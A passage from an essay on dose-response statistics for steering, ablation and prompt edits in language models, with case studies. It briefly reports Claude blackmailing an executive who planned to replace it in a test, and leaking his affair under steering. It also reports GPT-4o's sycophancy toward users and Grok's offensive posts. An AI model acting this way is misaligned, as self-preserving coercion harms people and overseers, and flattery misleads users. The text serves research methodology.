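A further assumption is that the curve is concave, meaning that its slope never increases, so each extra unit of dose adds no more than the one before. *Identifying the Distribution of Treatment Effects under Support Restrictions* (2014) writes this as an inequality between the slopes of neighbouring segments. For doses 0, 0.5 and 1, the inequality is

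(μ(0.5) − 0.10) / 0.5 ≥ (0.40 − μ(0.5)) / 0.5

which gives μ(0.5) ≥ 0.25. For doses 0, 1 and 2, it is

(0.40 − 0.10) / 1 ≥ (μ(2) − 0.40) / 1

which gives μ(2) ≤ 0.70. Okumura and Usui (2014), in *Concave-monotone treatment response and monotone treatment selection*, draw the same result as a picture. A straight line through two points on a concave curve is a lower limit between them, and its extension is an upper limit beyond them.

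| Assumption about the curve | Rate at dose 0.5 | Rate at dose 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0–100% | 0–100% |
| Never falls | 10–40% | 40–100% |
| Never falls and is concave | 25–40% | 40–70% |
| Is a straight line | 25% | 70% |

These ranges hold for one dose at a time. If a concave curve that never falls has already reached 40% at dose 0.5, it has stopped rising, so it must also be at 40% at dose 2.

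The limits are also subject to sampling error because they are calculated from two measured averages. With 100 independent answers at each level, the standard error is about 3 points for the 25% floor at dose 0.5 and about 10 points for the 70% ceiling at dose 2. The ceiling's error is larger because the ceiling equals 2μ(1) − μ(0), which doubles any error in μ(1). Extrapolating from two levels is therefore imprecise even if the curve is concave.

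Manski's (2003) "Law of Decreasing Credibility", from *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions*, states that stronger assumptions make an inference less credible. The straight line in the last row of the table is the strongest assumption there, and readers make it, perhaps without noticing, when they take half the dose to have half the effect. In *More on Monotone Instrumental Variables*, Manski and Pepper (2008) describe a strict version, in which everyone's response is linear with the same slope, and call it "rarely credible". The average curve can be straight even if slopes differ between items, but two points can't confirm that it is.

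### Reasons to accept or doubt the assumptions

Economists can often defend these shapes with theory, such as the idea that demand doesn't rise with price. No comparable theory covers language models, so support for a shape has to come from other experiments or from how the intervention works.

We can imagine that each request has a flip point, the dose at which the model starts to refuse it. If no request flips back at a higher dose, the average curve can't fall. The curve also can't fall if newly refused requests outnumber those that flip back at every step. This weaker condition is enough because the experimenter only needs to assume that the average response doesn't fall as the dose rises, whereas Manski assumes this for each person.

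Measured curves on similar models are the best evidence that a curve won't fall. Some of the steering curves described earlier rose steadily over a limited range of coefficients, while others turned down once the text started to degenerate. An experimenter who assumes that a curve never falls should therefore limit the assumption to doses at which they have checked that the output is still coherent.

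A behavior can also peak at partial ablation. Suppose an activation of −1 makes a model answer "yes", +1 makes it answer "no", and values near 0 make it say it is unsure. Blending from −1 to +1 passes through 0, so "unsure" could be rare at both ends and common in the middle. Comparing only full ablation with no ablation would not show this peak.

Concavity is harder to defend. It requires each extra unit of dose to flip no more requests than the unit before, starting from the first. Many requests may flip only at a substantial dose, and in that case the curve starts slowly and then steepens. The earlier Hill curve with h = 2 passes through 10%, 26% and 50% at doses 0, 2 and 4. Someone who measured only doses 0 and 2 and assumed concavity would conclude that the rate at dose 4 was at most 42%.

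The assumption is more reasonable when the behaviour is already common at dose 0. An S-shaped curve flattens above its midpoint, so an instruction that already works 70% of the time probably has diminishing returns to strengthening. (A third level can test for curvature, as the next section explains.)

### Straight on one scale, curved on another

Even with many levels, calling a rate's dose-response curve "linear" is incomplete without saying whether the rate or its log-odds rises in a straight line. Suppose a behaviour occurs in 1% of answers at dose 0 and 50% at dose 1. If the rate rises in a straight line, it is 25.5% at dose 0.5. If the log-odds rise in a straight line from −4.60 to 0, they are −2.30 at dose 0.5, which is a rate of about 9%.

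The difference matters if the behaviour is harmful and the highest acceptable rate is 5%. The dose must stay below 0.08 if the line is straight in rates, but can go up to 0.36 if it is straight in log-odds. Both lines fit the two measurements exactly, and many steering curves are closer to straight in log-odds, so there is no particular reason to default to the usual straight line between two percentages.

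Whether a curve is concave also depends on the scale. In the example with 10% and 40%, a straight line in log-odds gives 21% at dose 0.5 and 80% at dose 2, both outside the ranges that concavity in the probability allowed. If the experimenter assumes diminishing returns in the log-odds instead, the ranges become 21–40% at dose 0.5 and 40–80% at dose 2.

Stretching the dose axis has a similar effect, as with the word limits. The assumption that the curve never falls still holds after all of these changes. If a rate never falls as the dose rises, neither do its log-odds, and relabeling the doses without changing their order can't make the curve fall either. This makes it the safest shape assumption for a two-level experiment, though it gives the widest ranges.

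### Contrasts near zero

A curve that is far from flat can produce a contrast close to zero in several ways, so such a contrast is not enough to conclude that the component or instruction doesn't matter.

The experiment may have been too small. Suppose an edit raises a rate from 10% to 20%, and the experimenter collects 50 answers at each level. The standard error of the difference is about 7 points, so the true 10-point effect would reach statistical significance only about 29% of the time.

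The outcome may already have been at the limit of its scale, as with GPT-2 small's score of 0% in arithmetic. Both levels may also lie on a plateau. The Hill curve mentioned above rises from 10% towards 90%, but doses of 16 and 32 give 85% and 89%. An experimenter who compared only those two doses would find almost no effect, although the intervention has a large effect at lower doses.

The two levels may lie on either side of a peak. On the peaked curve from the first table, the rate is 10% at dose 0 and 14% at dose 2, but reaches 74% between them. Opposite changes in individual answers can also cancel out when two levels are compared. If an edit corrects 20% of the answers and spoils another 20%, average accuracy stays the same. Researchers can detect this by running every item at both levels, if they also repeat runs to measure how many answers change by chance.

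A confidence interval can separate "we found no effect" from "the effect is smaller than x". For two rates p₀ and p₁, measured on n₀ and n₁ independent answers, the 95% interval for the difference is approximately

(p₁ − p₀) ± 1.96 · √( p₀(1 − p₀)/n₀ + p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ )

Suppose that the experimenter decides beforehand that a change of less than 5 points would be unimportant, and then measures 10% and 11%. With 200 answers at each level, the interval runs from −5.0 to +7.0 points. It includes zero, but also changes large enough to matter, so the experiment has found no effect and hasn't ruled one out. With 2,000 answers at each level it runs from −0.9 to +2.9, and the experimenter can say that the effect is smaller than 5 points. (If the same items run at both levels, the standard error is instead the standard deviation of the per-item differences divided by √n. Formal tests of equivalence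 at the 5% level use a 90% interval, with 1.64 in place of 1.96.)

Even the narrow interval concerns only those two doses. To conclude that the curve is flat between them, the experimenter must also assume that it never falls, or that it never rises. Every value in between then lies between the two averages, so a small contrast rules out a large effect at a middle dose. There could still be a threshold just above the higher dose.

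### Gratitude and loss of control at five doses

In *Can Activation Steering Substitute for Prompt-Based Affective Priming in LLM Digital Twins?*, Fan (2026) reports an experiment in which the choice of a single dose would have changed the conclusion. Psychologists sometimes induce an emotion by asking people to write about an event, then measure the emotion with a questionnaire. Fan had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct play 100 real people, using a profile of about 2,000 words for each. In one condition the model, in character, wrote about a time it felt grateful and then rated its gratitude from 1 to 7. In the control condition it wrote about its morning routine.

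Fan then tried to replace the writing with steering. The steering vector came from contrasting human participants' texts about feeling grateful with their texts about morning routines. Fan rescaled it to length 1, multiplied it by 1.8, 2.5, 3.2 or 3.9, and added it at three middle layers while the model answered the questionnaire. The model had not written anything beforehand. At dose 0, it answered the same questionnaire without steering. In a parallel experiment, Fan used memories of having no control over a situation and asked the model how much control it felt. Effective steering should lower that score.

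With the written prompt, gratitude averaged 4.85 and sense of control averaged 3.90. The table gives the averages under steering, with the number of usable questionnaires out of 100 in brackets. Differences from the written prompt are calculated over the same personas.

| Dose | Gratitude | Difference from written prompt | Sense of control | Difference from written prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.85 (100) | −0.99 | 4.25 (97) | +0.37 |
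| 1.8 | 3.97 (100) | −0.88 | 3.14 (97) | −0.76 |
| 2.5 | 4.55 (100) | −0.29 | 2.92 (93) | −1.02 |
| 3.2 | 5.72 (97) | +0.86 | 2.86 (91) | −1.06 |
| 3.9 | 6.19 (72) | +1.33 | 2.39 (77) | −1.59 |

For gratitude, steering was much weaker than the written prompt at the lowest dose and stronger at the highest. The standardised effects (the average difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences across personas) were −0.85 and 1.20. Fan estimates that the two methods match at a dose of about 2.7. For sense of control, steering was already stronger than the written prompt at the lowest dose, with a standardised effect of −0.76, so the two methods did not match within the tested range above zero.

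A study that tested only the dose of 1.8 would have concluded that steering can't replace the prompt because it is too weak for gratitude and too strong for loss of control. It might then have tried to explain why one feeling is harder to steer than the other. A study at 3.9 would have found steering too strong for both, with no such contrast to explain. At 2.5, the shortfall in gratitude was only 0.29 and no longer significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so a study at that dose alone might have reported that steering can replace the prompt.

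The conclusion would also have depended on which outcome was measured. On a separate measure of feeling moved and uplifted, the gratitude vector at 1.8 gave 3.73, almost the same as the 3.70 after writing. Fan warns that a non-significant difference doesn't establish equivalence, and also shows that steering accounts for only part of the match. Without steering, the model already scored 3.51 when it skipped the writing task, compared with 3.12 when it wrote about its morning routine.

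Compared with no steering, the dose of 1.8 raised gratitude by 0.12 points (p = 0.207). In a study with only these two levels, this would probably have been reported as a null result. The reported t-value of 1.27 implies a standard error of about 0.09 and a 95% interval from roughly −0.07 to 0.31. These data support the claim that this dose adds less than a third of a point, but not the claim that gratitude is insensitive to the vector. At a dose of 3.9, the vector raised gratitude by 2.24 points.

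Fan's middle doses also make it possible to check the shape assumptions. If an experimenter had measured gratitude only at 0 and 3.9, assuming that the curve never falls would have put the average at 1.8 between 3.85 and 6.19, which includes the measured 3.97. Also assuming diminishing returns (a concave curve) would have raised the lower limit to 4.93, almost a full point above the measured value. For sense of control, where scores fall, diminishing returns implies an average of at most 3.39 at 1.8, and the measured 3.14 is within that limit. Diminishing returns was therefore a poor assumption for gratitude and a fair one for sense of control, even though the model and method were the same.

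The missing questionnaires complicate the highest dose. Another model extracted the ratings from Llama's answers, and at 3.9 it could find a complete set for only 72 personas in the gratitude experiment and 77 in the other. The 28 missing personas might have scored differently from the rest. Manski gives limits for this situation, which come from replacing every missing value with the lowest and then the highest possible one:

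0.72 × 6.19 + 0.28 × 1 = 4.74

0.72 × 6.19 + 0.28 × 7 = 6.42

The written prompt's 4.85 lies just inside this range, so the 72 usable questionnaires don't strictly prove that steering exceeded it at the highest dose. The result would reverse only if the missing personas had averaged below about 1.4, which is much less grateful than with no steering. At a dose of 3.2, where only three questionnaires were missing, the lower limit is 5.58, so the excess over the prompt is secure apart from sampling error. For sense of control at 3.9, even the least favourable values give an average of 3.45, below the written prompt's 3.90.

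### When two levels are enough

Many ablations inform a decision between two settings. When xAI traced Grok's posts to three lines of its instructions, it had to decide whether to keep those lines, and it didn't need to know the effect of keeping half of them. A team about to ship a new sentence in a system prompt, or revert one, can decide by comparing the prompt with and without that sentence, which requires no assumption about the curve. Testing intermediate wordings would use runs on prompts that the team doesn't intend to deploy. The team does need test items that resemble real use, and it needs to test with the same model and surrounding prompt that it will deploy.

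Two extreme levels are also efficient for detecting whether an effect exists, because if the curve never falls, no other pair of levels in the range can show a larger difference in outcome. The model that refuses 10% of requests at dose 0 and 40% at dose 1 might, for example, refuse 25% at dose 0.5. An experimenter would then need about 29 answers per level for an 80% chance of detecting the difference between doses 0 and 1, but about 97 per level for the difference between 0 and 0.5. If the curve is straight and the noise is the same everywhere, spreading the runs evenly over five levels from 0 to 1 takes twice as many runs in total to estimate the slope as precisely as using only the two extremes.

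That efficiency disappears if the curve turns down. On the peaked curve, detecting the 4-point difference between doses 0 and 2 would take more than 1,100 answers at each level, while comparing dose 0 with the peak would take fewer than ten. Answers also tend to become unusable at extreme doses, as they did in Fan's experiment. When an intervention's curve is unfamiliar, a short pilot at a few doses can show whether the largest one is a sensible choice for the main runs.

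## What three to five levels add

Adding a third level halfway between the other two is the cheapest way to test whether a curve bends. Scale the dose so that the highest level is 1, and write y(0), y(½) and y(1) for the three measured averages. If the response curve is straight, the middle average lies halfway between the outer ones, apart from chance. The departure from a straight line is therefore

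C = y(½) − [y(0) + y(1)] / 2

On a rising curve, a positive C means the first half of the dose has more effect than the second half, and a negative C means the opposite.

### Detecting a bend

Suppose that each level gets n independent runs and that single outcomes have variance σ² at every level. Each average then has variance σ²/n. Halving an average divides its variance by four, and the variances of independent averages add up, so

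Var(C) = σ²/n + σ²/(4n) + σ²/(4n) = 1.5σ²/n

The end-to-end contrast Δ = y(1) − y(0) has variance 2σ²/n. The experiment therefore measures the departure C slightly more precisely than the effect Δ, but C is usually much smaller. If the true curve never falls, its middle value lies between the outer two, so C can be at most half of Δ, and it reaches half only if the entire effect occurs on one side of the middle dose.

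An instruction might lengthen answers by 20 words at full dose, with a standard deviation of 50 words in answer length. With 100 runs per level, the standard error of Δ is √(2 × 2500 / 100) = 7.1 words, which gives about an 80% chance of detecting the effect. If half the dose adds 15 of the 20 words, the bend is substantial, because the first half of the dose adds three times as many words as the second. But C is only 5 words and its standard error is 6.1, so the experiment would have about a 13% chance of detecting the bend. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 1,180 runs per level, about twelve times as many as detecting the full effect takes.

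Detecting a bend of size C takes 0.75 · (Δ/C)² times as many runs per level as detecting an effect of size Δ. On a curve that never falls, even the sharpest possible bend takes three times as many runs.

If the experimenter in this example measured C at 5 words, the 95% interval would run from −7 to 17. For an effect of 20 words, that interval includes a curve that has barely moved by the middle dose, a straight line, and a curve that peaks in the middle at 27 words. A report of "no significant departure from linearity" would be true, but readers would learn almost nothing about the shape from it.

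Running every item at all three levels can help a lot, as it does with two. The standard error of C is then the standard deviation of the per-item values of C divided by √n.

Even a precise C of zero doesn't establish a straight line. Rates of 10%, 50% and 90% at the three levels fit both a straight line and an S-shaped curve that rises almost entirely near the middle dose. Adding levels at ¼ and ¾ would distinguish the two, because the line passes through 30% and 70% there, while a steep S-shaped curve stays close to 10% and 90%.

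### Counting parameters

Fitting a straight line means estimating two parameters. A quadratic has three, and the Hill curve has four (E0, Emax, EC50 and h). A curve with as many parameters as there are levels can often pass through every average exactly, in which case the fit can't show that the formula is wrong. Testing the formula therefore takes at least three levels for a line, four for a quadratic and five for the Hill curve. More runs at the existing levels make the averages more precise but don't substitute for another level. Fixing a parameter in advance, such as h = 1, reduces the number of levels needed by one, but that parameter's value is then assumed rather than estimated from the data.

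A toxicology study, *Leveraging ontologies to predict biological activity of chemicals across genes* (2025), fits Hill and similar curves only when at least four distinct doses are available. Pinto requires at least five doses, spanning a fourfold range that contains the midpoint. Only one of the 25 pairs of chat and agent sweeps in an earlier study's raw data met that rule.

To see what four levels leave open, take the Hill curve from the first section, which passes through 10%, 26%, 50% and 74% at doses 0, 2, 4 and 8. Treat those as four measured rates. A second curve with four parameters also fits them exactly:

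P(d) = 0.10 + 0.064 · d^1.966 · 0.8^d

This curve peaks at 75%, near dose 8.8, and then falls back towards 10%.

| Dose | Hill curve | Peaked curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 15% |
| 3 | 39% | 38% |
| 6 | 65% | 67% |
| 12 | 82% | 68% |
| 16 | 85% | 52% |
| 32 | 89% | 15% |

Between the tested doses, the two curves never differ by more than 2 points, so either will do for predicting the result at dose 3. Both are smooth, though, and a curve with sudden jumps could fit the four results and still be far from both in between. Beyond dose 8, the two curves soon lead to opposite decisions, and the four results don't favour either. Telling them apart would take thousands of answers at dose 6, but probably only a few dozen at dose 16.

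R², the share of the variation in the averages that a fitted curve accounts for, can be high even when the curve is wrong. Both curves have an R² of 1. A straight line fitted to the same four points has an R² of 0.98, but it predicts a rate of 141% at dose 16.

*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reduces each steering curve to one slope, and justifies this for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by showing that a straight line reaches an R² of at least 0.90 for all five moral foundations it steers. A slope can be a fair summary within the tested range, but a straight line would also reach that R² on the four invented rates. *Why Steering Works* (2026) fits curves derived from its own theory, gets R² values mostly above 0.95, and takes this as confirmation of the theory. Confirmation does require a good fit, but a rival formula might have fitted as well or better.

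### Trend, reversals and form

"The effect increases with dose" can mean that there is a trend, that the curve never reverses, or that the curve has a particular form. These claims need different evidence:

| Claim | How to test it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The outcome tends to rise with the dose | Trend test | Reversals and form |
| The outcome never falls as the dose rises | Adjacent contrasts or isotonic regression | Form, and dips between levels |
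| The outcome follows a given formula | Comparison with other fitted formulas | Doses outside the tested range |

The simplest trend test fits a straight line and checks whether its slope differs from zero, without assuming that the true curve is straight. When the right scale for the dose is unknown, Tukey's trend test fits separate lines against the dose, its rank and its logarithm, takes the strongest of the three results, and corrects the p-value for that choice.

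Suppose that the rates at doses 0, 1, 2 and 3 are 20%, 45%, 70% and 55%, with 200 independent answers at each dose. The fitted slope is 13 points per unit of dose with a standard error of 1.4, so the upward trend is very unlikely to be due to chance. The trend test combines all four levels, and the 50-point rise over the first two steps outweighs the 15-point drop at the last.

The reversal appears in the adjacent contrasts, which are the differences between neighbouring levels. The rate falls by 15 points from dose 2 to dose 3, with a standard error of 4.8 points and a p-value of about 0.002, or 0.005 after correction for testing three steps. The upward trend is also statistically significant.

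Isotonic regression tests all the steps together. It pools neighbouring levels that are in the wrong order to find the non-decreasing sequence closest to the data, which here is 20%, 45%, 62.5% and 62.5%. The experimenter then simulates many experiments from that sequence and counts how often chance alone produces a misfit as large as the observed one.

Even if no step shows a significant fall, the curve may still reverse, so the experimenter should report the largest fall the confidence intervals allow, for example "no step lowers the rate by more than 4 points".

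To test a form, the experimenter fits several formulas and compares them, either on levels left out of the fit or with a score such as AIC, which penalises each extra parameter. Pinto tried five formulas on five pairs of steering curves. The four-parameter S-shaped curve chosen in advance had the best AIC for only one pair. The estimated shift in the midpoint between chat and agent settings varied by up to a factor of three across formulas, but its sign was the same in all 25 combinations of formula and pair. Pinto therefore defends only the sign.

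*Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace* (2026) steered models' verdicts on whether an answer was correct, using seven doses from −1 to 1, and reports the results as slopes. With yes-or-no verdicts, each unit of dose moved the log-odds of "correct" against "incorrect" by 2.39, compared with 0.002 for directions fitted to shuffled labels. This is strong evidence of a trend, but a slope can't show whether the response was linear or ever reversed direction, which seven doses would be enough to check.

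*Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) describes its dose-response relationships as monotonic, meaning that they never change direction, but also as having a flip point, a sweet spot and a collapse point. An outcome that is best at a middle dose must change direction, so the two descriptions can both be right only if they concern different outcomes. For example, the strength of the emotion might keep rising while the quality of the text collapses.

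### Published curves that turn

Researchers who test a wide range of steering coefficients often find that the response reverses direction. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours, including personality traits, deception, punctuation habits and the personas of public figures. They varied the coefficient from 1 to 20, and GPT-4.1 scored the answers from 0 to 100 for the trait, coherence and relevance. Trait expression rose and then fell, as described in the first section, and relevance fell along with coherence.

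For most personas, the slope of the trait score over the whole range was negative. An experimenter who reported only that slope, or tested only coefficients above the peak, would conclude that a vector built to strengthen a trait weakens it. Vectors built from few examples also peaked at lower coefficients than vectors built from many, so the best coefficient for one vector may not be the best for another vector for the same behaviour.

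In *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, Yap (2026) found several dose-response shapes within one model, Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B. The model acted as an agent that could run code, search the web, read and write files, or ask the user for help. Yap built steering vectors for five traits and ran the same 50 scenarios under each condition. The main outcomes were the average numbers of calls asking the user for help and of proactive tool calls (all other calls). Yap also recorded the share of scenarios with no tool calls as a rough indicator of incoherent output.

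| Coefficient | Autonomy: proactive calls | Autonomy: no calls | Tool use: proactive calls | Tool use: no calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 38% | 0.30 | 38% |
| 1 | 0.88 | 22% | 0.72 | 52% |
| 2 | 2.10 | 30% | 1.48 | 58% |
| 3 | 1.92 | 36% | 4.00 | 26% |
| 5 | 0.00 | 100% | – | – |

As the dose of the autonomy vector increased, proactive calls rose, levelled off and then collapsed. The deference vector produced a similar rise and fall. The vectors for persistence and risk calibration made the model ask the user less often without making it act more. Yap calls the tool-use vector's pattern a phase transition because middle doses left more scenarios without any tool call, while the highest dose made the model search the web constantly.

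Fewer levels would have led to different conclusions. With only coefficients 0 and 5, the autonomy vector appears to stop the model from acting, while with 0, 1 and 2 it appears to work better as the coefficient increases. For the tool-use vector, the share of scenarios without a call is 20 points higher at 2 than at 0, but 12 points lower at 3 than at 0. An experimenter who stopped at 2 would have seen steady deterioration and missed the reversal at 3.

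Whether the tool-use curve reverses direction also depends on which outcome is measured. The average number of proactive calls rises at every step. Yap's chart shows the standardised effect, the change in the average divided by the standard deviation, which rises from 0.32 to 0.63, then falls to 0.39. It falls because the standard deviation grew faster than the average. The published figures imply a standard deviation of about 13 calls at the highest dose, where the average is 4, so a few scenarios with very many calls probably account for much of that average.

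With 50 scenarios per condition, parts of these shapes are uncertain. If the runs are treated as independent, the 95% interval for the rise from 38% to 58% without a call is about 1 to 39 points. It would include zero after correcting for the number of comparisons. The later fall from 58% to 26% is much clearer. The jump in proactive calls from 1.48 to 4.00 is only about 1.3 times its standard error.

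A fall after a peak can also mean that the behaviour has changed into something the outcome measure doesn't count. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) describes steering an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a test where the model, playing an email assistant, learns that an executive who plans to replace it is having an affair. Without steering, the model resorted to blackmail in 22% of runs. Moderate steering towards anger raised that rate, but at high strengths the model revealed the affair to the whole company instead, so the blackmail rate alone could make the strongest dose look safer than a moderate one.

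The shape of the dose-response curve also depends on the layer where the experimenter steers. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) tested a range of coefficients and layers in Llama-3.3-70B. Adding a fixed vector for compassion worked best at layer 29, but beyond layer 30 high coefficients severely damaged coherence. In the study of correctness verdicts, the slope for one answer format was 0.49 halfway through the model and −0.16 at 90% of its depth. Pooling results from several layers could therefore hide a turn in the curve or create a false one.

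### Average curves and individual items

An average curve can rise at every level even if the curves for many individual items do not. Cacioli (2026), in *Repetition Without Exclusivity*, trained 45 small language models on speech addressed to children. The models had three sizes, from 2.9 to 33.5 million parameters, and trained for 5, 10 or 20 passes through the data, with five models for each combination. Each test text introduced two objects, such as a ball and a cup, repeated one of the names zero to three times, and stopped before a noun. The dose was the number of repetitions, and the outcome was the log-probability of the repeated noun minus that of the other noun.

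For each combination of size and training, Cacioli tested five pairs of nouns on each of five models, which gave 25 item curves. The average slope was positive in all nine combinations, and every trend was significant (p < 0.002). In three combinations, all 25 curves rose at every step. Among the largest models with the longest training, only 12 of 25 did, although the group's average slope, 1.07 per repetition, was among the steepest.

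Cacioli reports that the reversals were concentrated at the second and third repetitions, and suggests that better models have learned that parents eventually change the subject. That could explain why each extra repetition adds less, but it doesn't by itself explain a fall, because a curve with diminishing returns can keep rising. In the largest models with the longest training, even the first repetition helped in only 60% of cases, so reversals in those models were not confined to high doses.

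The share of items that never reverse also depends on the number of levels. If each step showed a rise in 78% of items, independently of the other steps, all three steps would show a rise in 47% of items, close to Cacioli's 12 in 25. With six equally reliable steps, the share would be 23%. These shares therefore aren't directly comparable between studies with different numbers of levels.

Abrupt changes in individual items can also produce a gradual average. Suppose each of 100 requests has its own flip point, a dose below which the model always complies and above which it always refuses. If 5 have flipped by dose 1, 20 by dose 2, 50 by dose 3, 80 by dose 4 and 95 by dose 5, the average refusal rate follows a smooth S-shaped curve, although no single request has a gradual response. The curve is less steep when the flip points are more spread out.

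The same averages could come from 100 identical requests, each refused with a probability of 5%, 20%, 50%, 80% and 95% at the five doses. Running every request ten times at dose 3 would tell the two cases apart. The model would refuse half of the requests every time and the other half never if each request has a flip point, but would refuse about 89% of them between three and seven times if the requests are identical. Raising the dose from 3 to 4 would switch 30 particular requests from never refused to always refused in the first case, and would raise the probability of refusal from 50% to 80% for every request in the second.

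*Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) set the strength of each steering vector so that the model's first attempts would average 30 out of 100. The individual scores fell mostly into two groups, one for answers that stayed on topic and one for answers that derailed completely. If these groups scored 90 and 0, for example, an average of 30 would mean that a third of the answers were fine and the rest were useless, with hardly any scoring near 30.

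Averaging can also hide peaks. If one item responds only at dose 1, another only at dose 2 and a third only at dose 3, the average across those doses is flat, although every item has a peak. Taimeskhanov and colleagues give a reason to expect this in steering, since in their simplified model the coefficient at which a word's probability peaks depends on the prompt. A flat or slowly rising average could therefore hide a best dose for each prompt, which plotting each item's curve would reveal.

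## Separating the effects of edits made together

Companies updating a product can rarely change one thing and hold everything else fixed. They ship several changes within a few weeks, users complain, and someone has to find out which change was responsible. In April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced complaints about Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to three changes:

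| Change | In effect | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default for how long the model reasons | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Bug that kept deleting earlier reasoning in sessions resumed after an hour's break | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| System prompt line asking for shorter text | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

Only the first two changes overlapped, for about twelve days, and a complaint from those days could be about either. Each change also affected a different part of the traffic, so the overall effect looked like a broad, inconsistent decline.

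The system prompt line contained two word limits. One was to "keep text between tool calls to ≤25 words" (a tool call is a request for an action such as running a program or opening a file). The other capped final responses at 100 words "unless the task requires more detail". Anthropic had tested the line for several weeks and seen no drop on the evaluations it ran. After the complaints, it used a broader set of evaluations and removed lines from the system prompt to measure the effect of each. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the line.

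This is reasonable evidence that the line did some harm in the full prompt, and enough to justify deleting it. But Anthropic also writes that the line hurt coding quality "in combination with other prompt changes". Removing the line from the full prompt can't show that the combination mattered, because a line that lowers quality by 3% in every prompt would give the same result. Anthropic would also need to test the line without the other changes, and the post doesn't report such a test.

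The ablation also doesn't show which limit mattered, because both were added and removed together. The 25-word limit seems more likely to have caused the damage because it has no exception for difficult tasks, but that is a guess. A limit of 50 words between tool calls might have achieved most of the reduction in text without harm, or it might have done just as much damage.

Anthropic doesn't say how many evaluations it ran. If it ran 20, the line affected none of them, and each had a 5% chance of showing a false drop, the chance of at least one false drop would be 64%. The drop appeared in both models, which makes chance a less likely explanation. If the models' errors were independent, the chance that at least one of the 20 evaluations would show a false drop in both would be about 5%.

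The post gives no margin of error for the 3% drop and doesn't specify whether it means three percentage points or 3% of the original score. If each version were tested on 500 independent tasks and succeeded on about 70% of them, the standard error of the difference would be 2.9 percentage points, about as large as the drop. Running the same tasks with and without the line would probably reduce the standard error.

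### Interactions and redundancy

Two edits interact when the effect of one depends on whether the other is present. Suppose a prompt scores 80 on some test, and a team considers adding two lines, A and B:

| | Without B | With B |
|---|---|---|
| Without A | 80 | 78 |
| With A | 78 | 70 |

Adding A alone costs 2 points, but removing A from the prompt that contains both lines gains 8. Both numbers are correct, and they measure the effect of A in different surroundings. The interaction is the difference between those effects:

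I = (score with both − score with B) − (score with A − score with neither)

I = (70 − 78) − (78 − 80) = −6

Without an interaction, the two lines together would lower the score by 4 points, to 76. Testing each line by adding it alone would therefore account for only 4 of the 10 points lost. Testing each by removing it would attribute 8 points to A and 8 to B, a total of 16, which is more than the actual loss.

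Now suppose that A and B are redundant, for instance because they give the same harmful instruction in different words:

| | Without B | With B |
|---|---|---|
| Without A | 80 | 70 |
| With A | 70 | 70 |

Removing either line alone changes nothing, because the other still causes the full loss. An experimenter who removes one line at a time would conclude that both are harmless, but removing them together gains 10 points, so the interaction is +10. The personalisation study described earlier, which deleted one sentence at a time, may have the same problem.

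The main effect of an edit is its effect averaged over the presence and absence of the other edits. In the first table, the main effect of A is the average of −2 and −8, or −5. In the second, it is the average of −10 and 0, which is also −5. B's main effect is also −5 in both tables. If a report gives only main effects, readers can't tell whether each line is nearly harmless on its own or as harmful as the pair.

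In the Claude Code investigation, a bug that deleted earlier reasoning interacted with an unrelated change to how Anthropic displayed reasoning. While Anthropic was looking for the bug, the display change suppressed it in most command-line sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tested external builds. A test of the bug's effect would have given different results with and without the display change.

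Whether two edits interact, and how strongly, depends on the scale used for the outcome. Suppose a behaviour occurs in 10% of answers with neither edit and in 30% with either one alone. If the effects add up in percentage points, the rate with both is 50%. If they add up in log-odds, it is 62%, because each edit multiplies the odds by 3.86. A measured rate of 62% is therefore an interaction of 12 points on the percentage scale but no interaction on the log-odds scale, so researchers who report an interaction should state which scale they used.

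Interactions are also harder to measure than main effects. Suppose each of the four versions gets n independent runs, and single outcomes have variance σ². The interaction adds and subtracts four averages, so its variance is 4σ²/n. The main effect is the average of two differences, so its variance is σ²/n. An interaction half as large as a main effect therefore takes 16 times as many runs to detect with the same reliability.

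### Adding or removing one edit at a time

OpenAI often tests adjustments to a model's training separately, then combines them and evaluates the combined model. In April 2025, it released an update that made GPT-4o flatter users, validate their doubts and fuel their anger. The update included changes involving user feedback, memory and fresher data, among others, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI's early assessment was that each change "had looked beneficial individually" but may have helped tip the model into sycophancy when combined with the others.

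One of these changes rewarded the model during training for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. That could be an interaction, if the main signal would still have limited sycophancy after any one change but not after all of them.

A simpler explanation is that each change made the model slightly more sycophantic and the effects added up. OpenAI's release process had no evaluation for sycophancy, so a change could look beneficial in every test and still make the model slightly more sycophantic. Testing the combined model would catch the problem under either explanation, but only if a test measured sycophancy.

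The fix also combined more than one change. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on a Sunday night and began restoring the old model the next day. The rollback removed all of the new model's changes at once, which was sensible in an emergency but didn't show which of them had caused the problem.

xAI worked in the other direction when it traced Grok's offensive posts to lines in its instructions. According to the company's statement in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, an update had unexpectedly brought in a set of deprecated instructions, and it was live for 16 hours. Besides the line about replying like a human, xAI's ablations pointed to one telling Grok that it was not afraid to offend "people who are politically correct" and another telling it to reflect the tone and context of a post. In the statement that Willison reproduced, xAI blames the instruction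 about tone and context in particular for making Grok go along with earlier posts in a thread, including unsavoury ones.

It is unclear from the statement whether any one of the three lines would have been enough to produce the behaviour. If all three were necessary, removing any one would have stopped it. If each was sufficient by itself, the behaviour would have continued until all three were removed. Testing all eight combinations of the lines being present or absent would distinguish these cases.

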